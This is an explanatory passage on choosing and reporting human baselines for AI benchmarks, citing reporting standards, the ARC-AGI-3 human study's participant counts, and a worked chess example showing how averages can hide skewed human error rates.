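Which people to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) aims to compare AI with the general population, so it recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Many benchmarks use narrower groups. According to *VISTA* (2026), AI GameStore used the median score of people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and Baby Vision tested 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. To test whether a chess model follows the rules as well as a beginner does, a tester needs to recruit beginners and decide whether they must first show that they know the rules.

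People recruited for one purpose may be a poor reference for another. Liu and colleagues collected 144 runs of the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 64 people, but their dataset includes only successful runs. They also told players that describing their thoughts in detail mattered more than finishing quickly. The recordings are useful for studying how people discover rules, but not for estimating how often people succeed or how fast they play.

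*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its requirements for human baselines apply just as well to chess or computer games. A report should describe the people tested, explain how the testers recruited and motivated them, give statistics on their performance, and explain how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

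The standard covers how clearly developers report a test, not the quality of the test itself. It also cites Kevin Wei and colleagues, who published a checklist for human baselines in 2025. They note that some reports call a model "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three major developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

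The ARC-AGI-3 study met these standards better than its headline did. The foundation described how it tested and paid people, and published step-by-step records of every attempt at the public games. Outsiders can use these records to calculate success rates that the foundation didn't emphasise. But the foundation reported 486 participants in its technical report and 458 in its announcement of the human data, and readers need to know whom the smaller figure leaves out.

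A tester should also report how much people's scores vary. Suppose 60 chess players each choose a move in the same 50 positions and make 120 illegal moves in total, a rate of 4%. If 45 players make none, 12 make one each, and three make 36 each, a model with a 4% rate matches the average but makes more illegal moves than 57 of the 60 people. The other three probably don't know one of the rules. If the tester had screened them out with a short quiz, the human rate would have been 0.4%, and the model's rate would have been about ten times as high.
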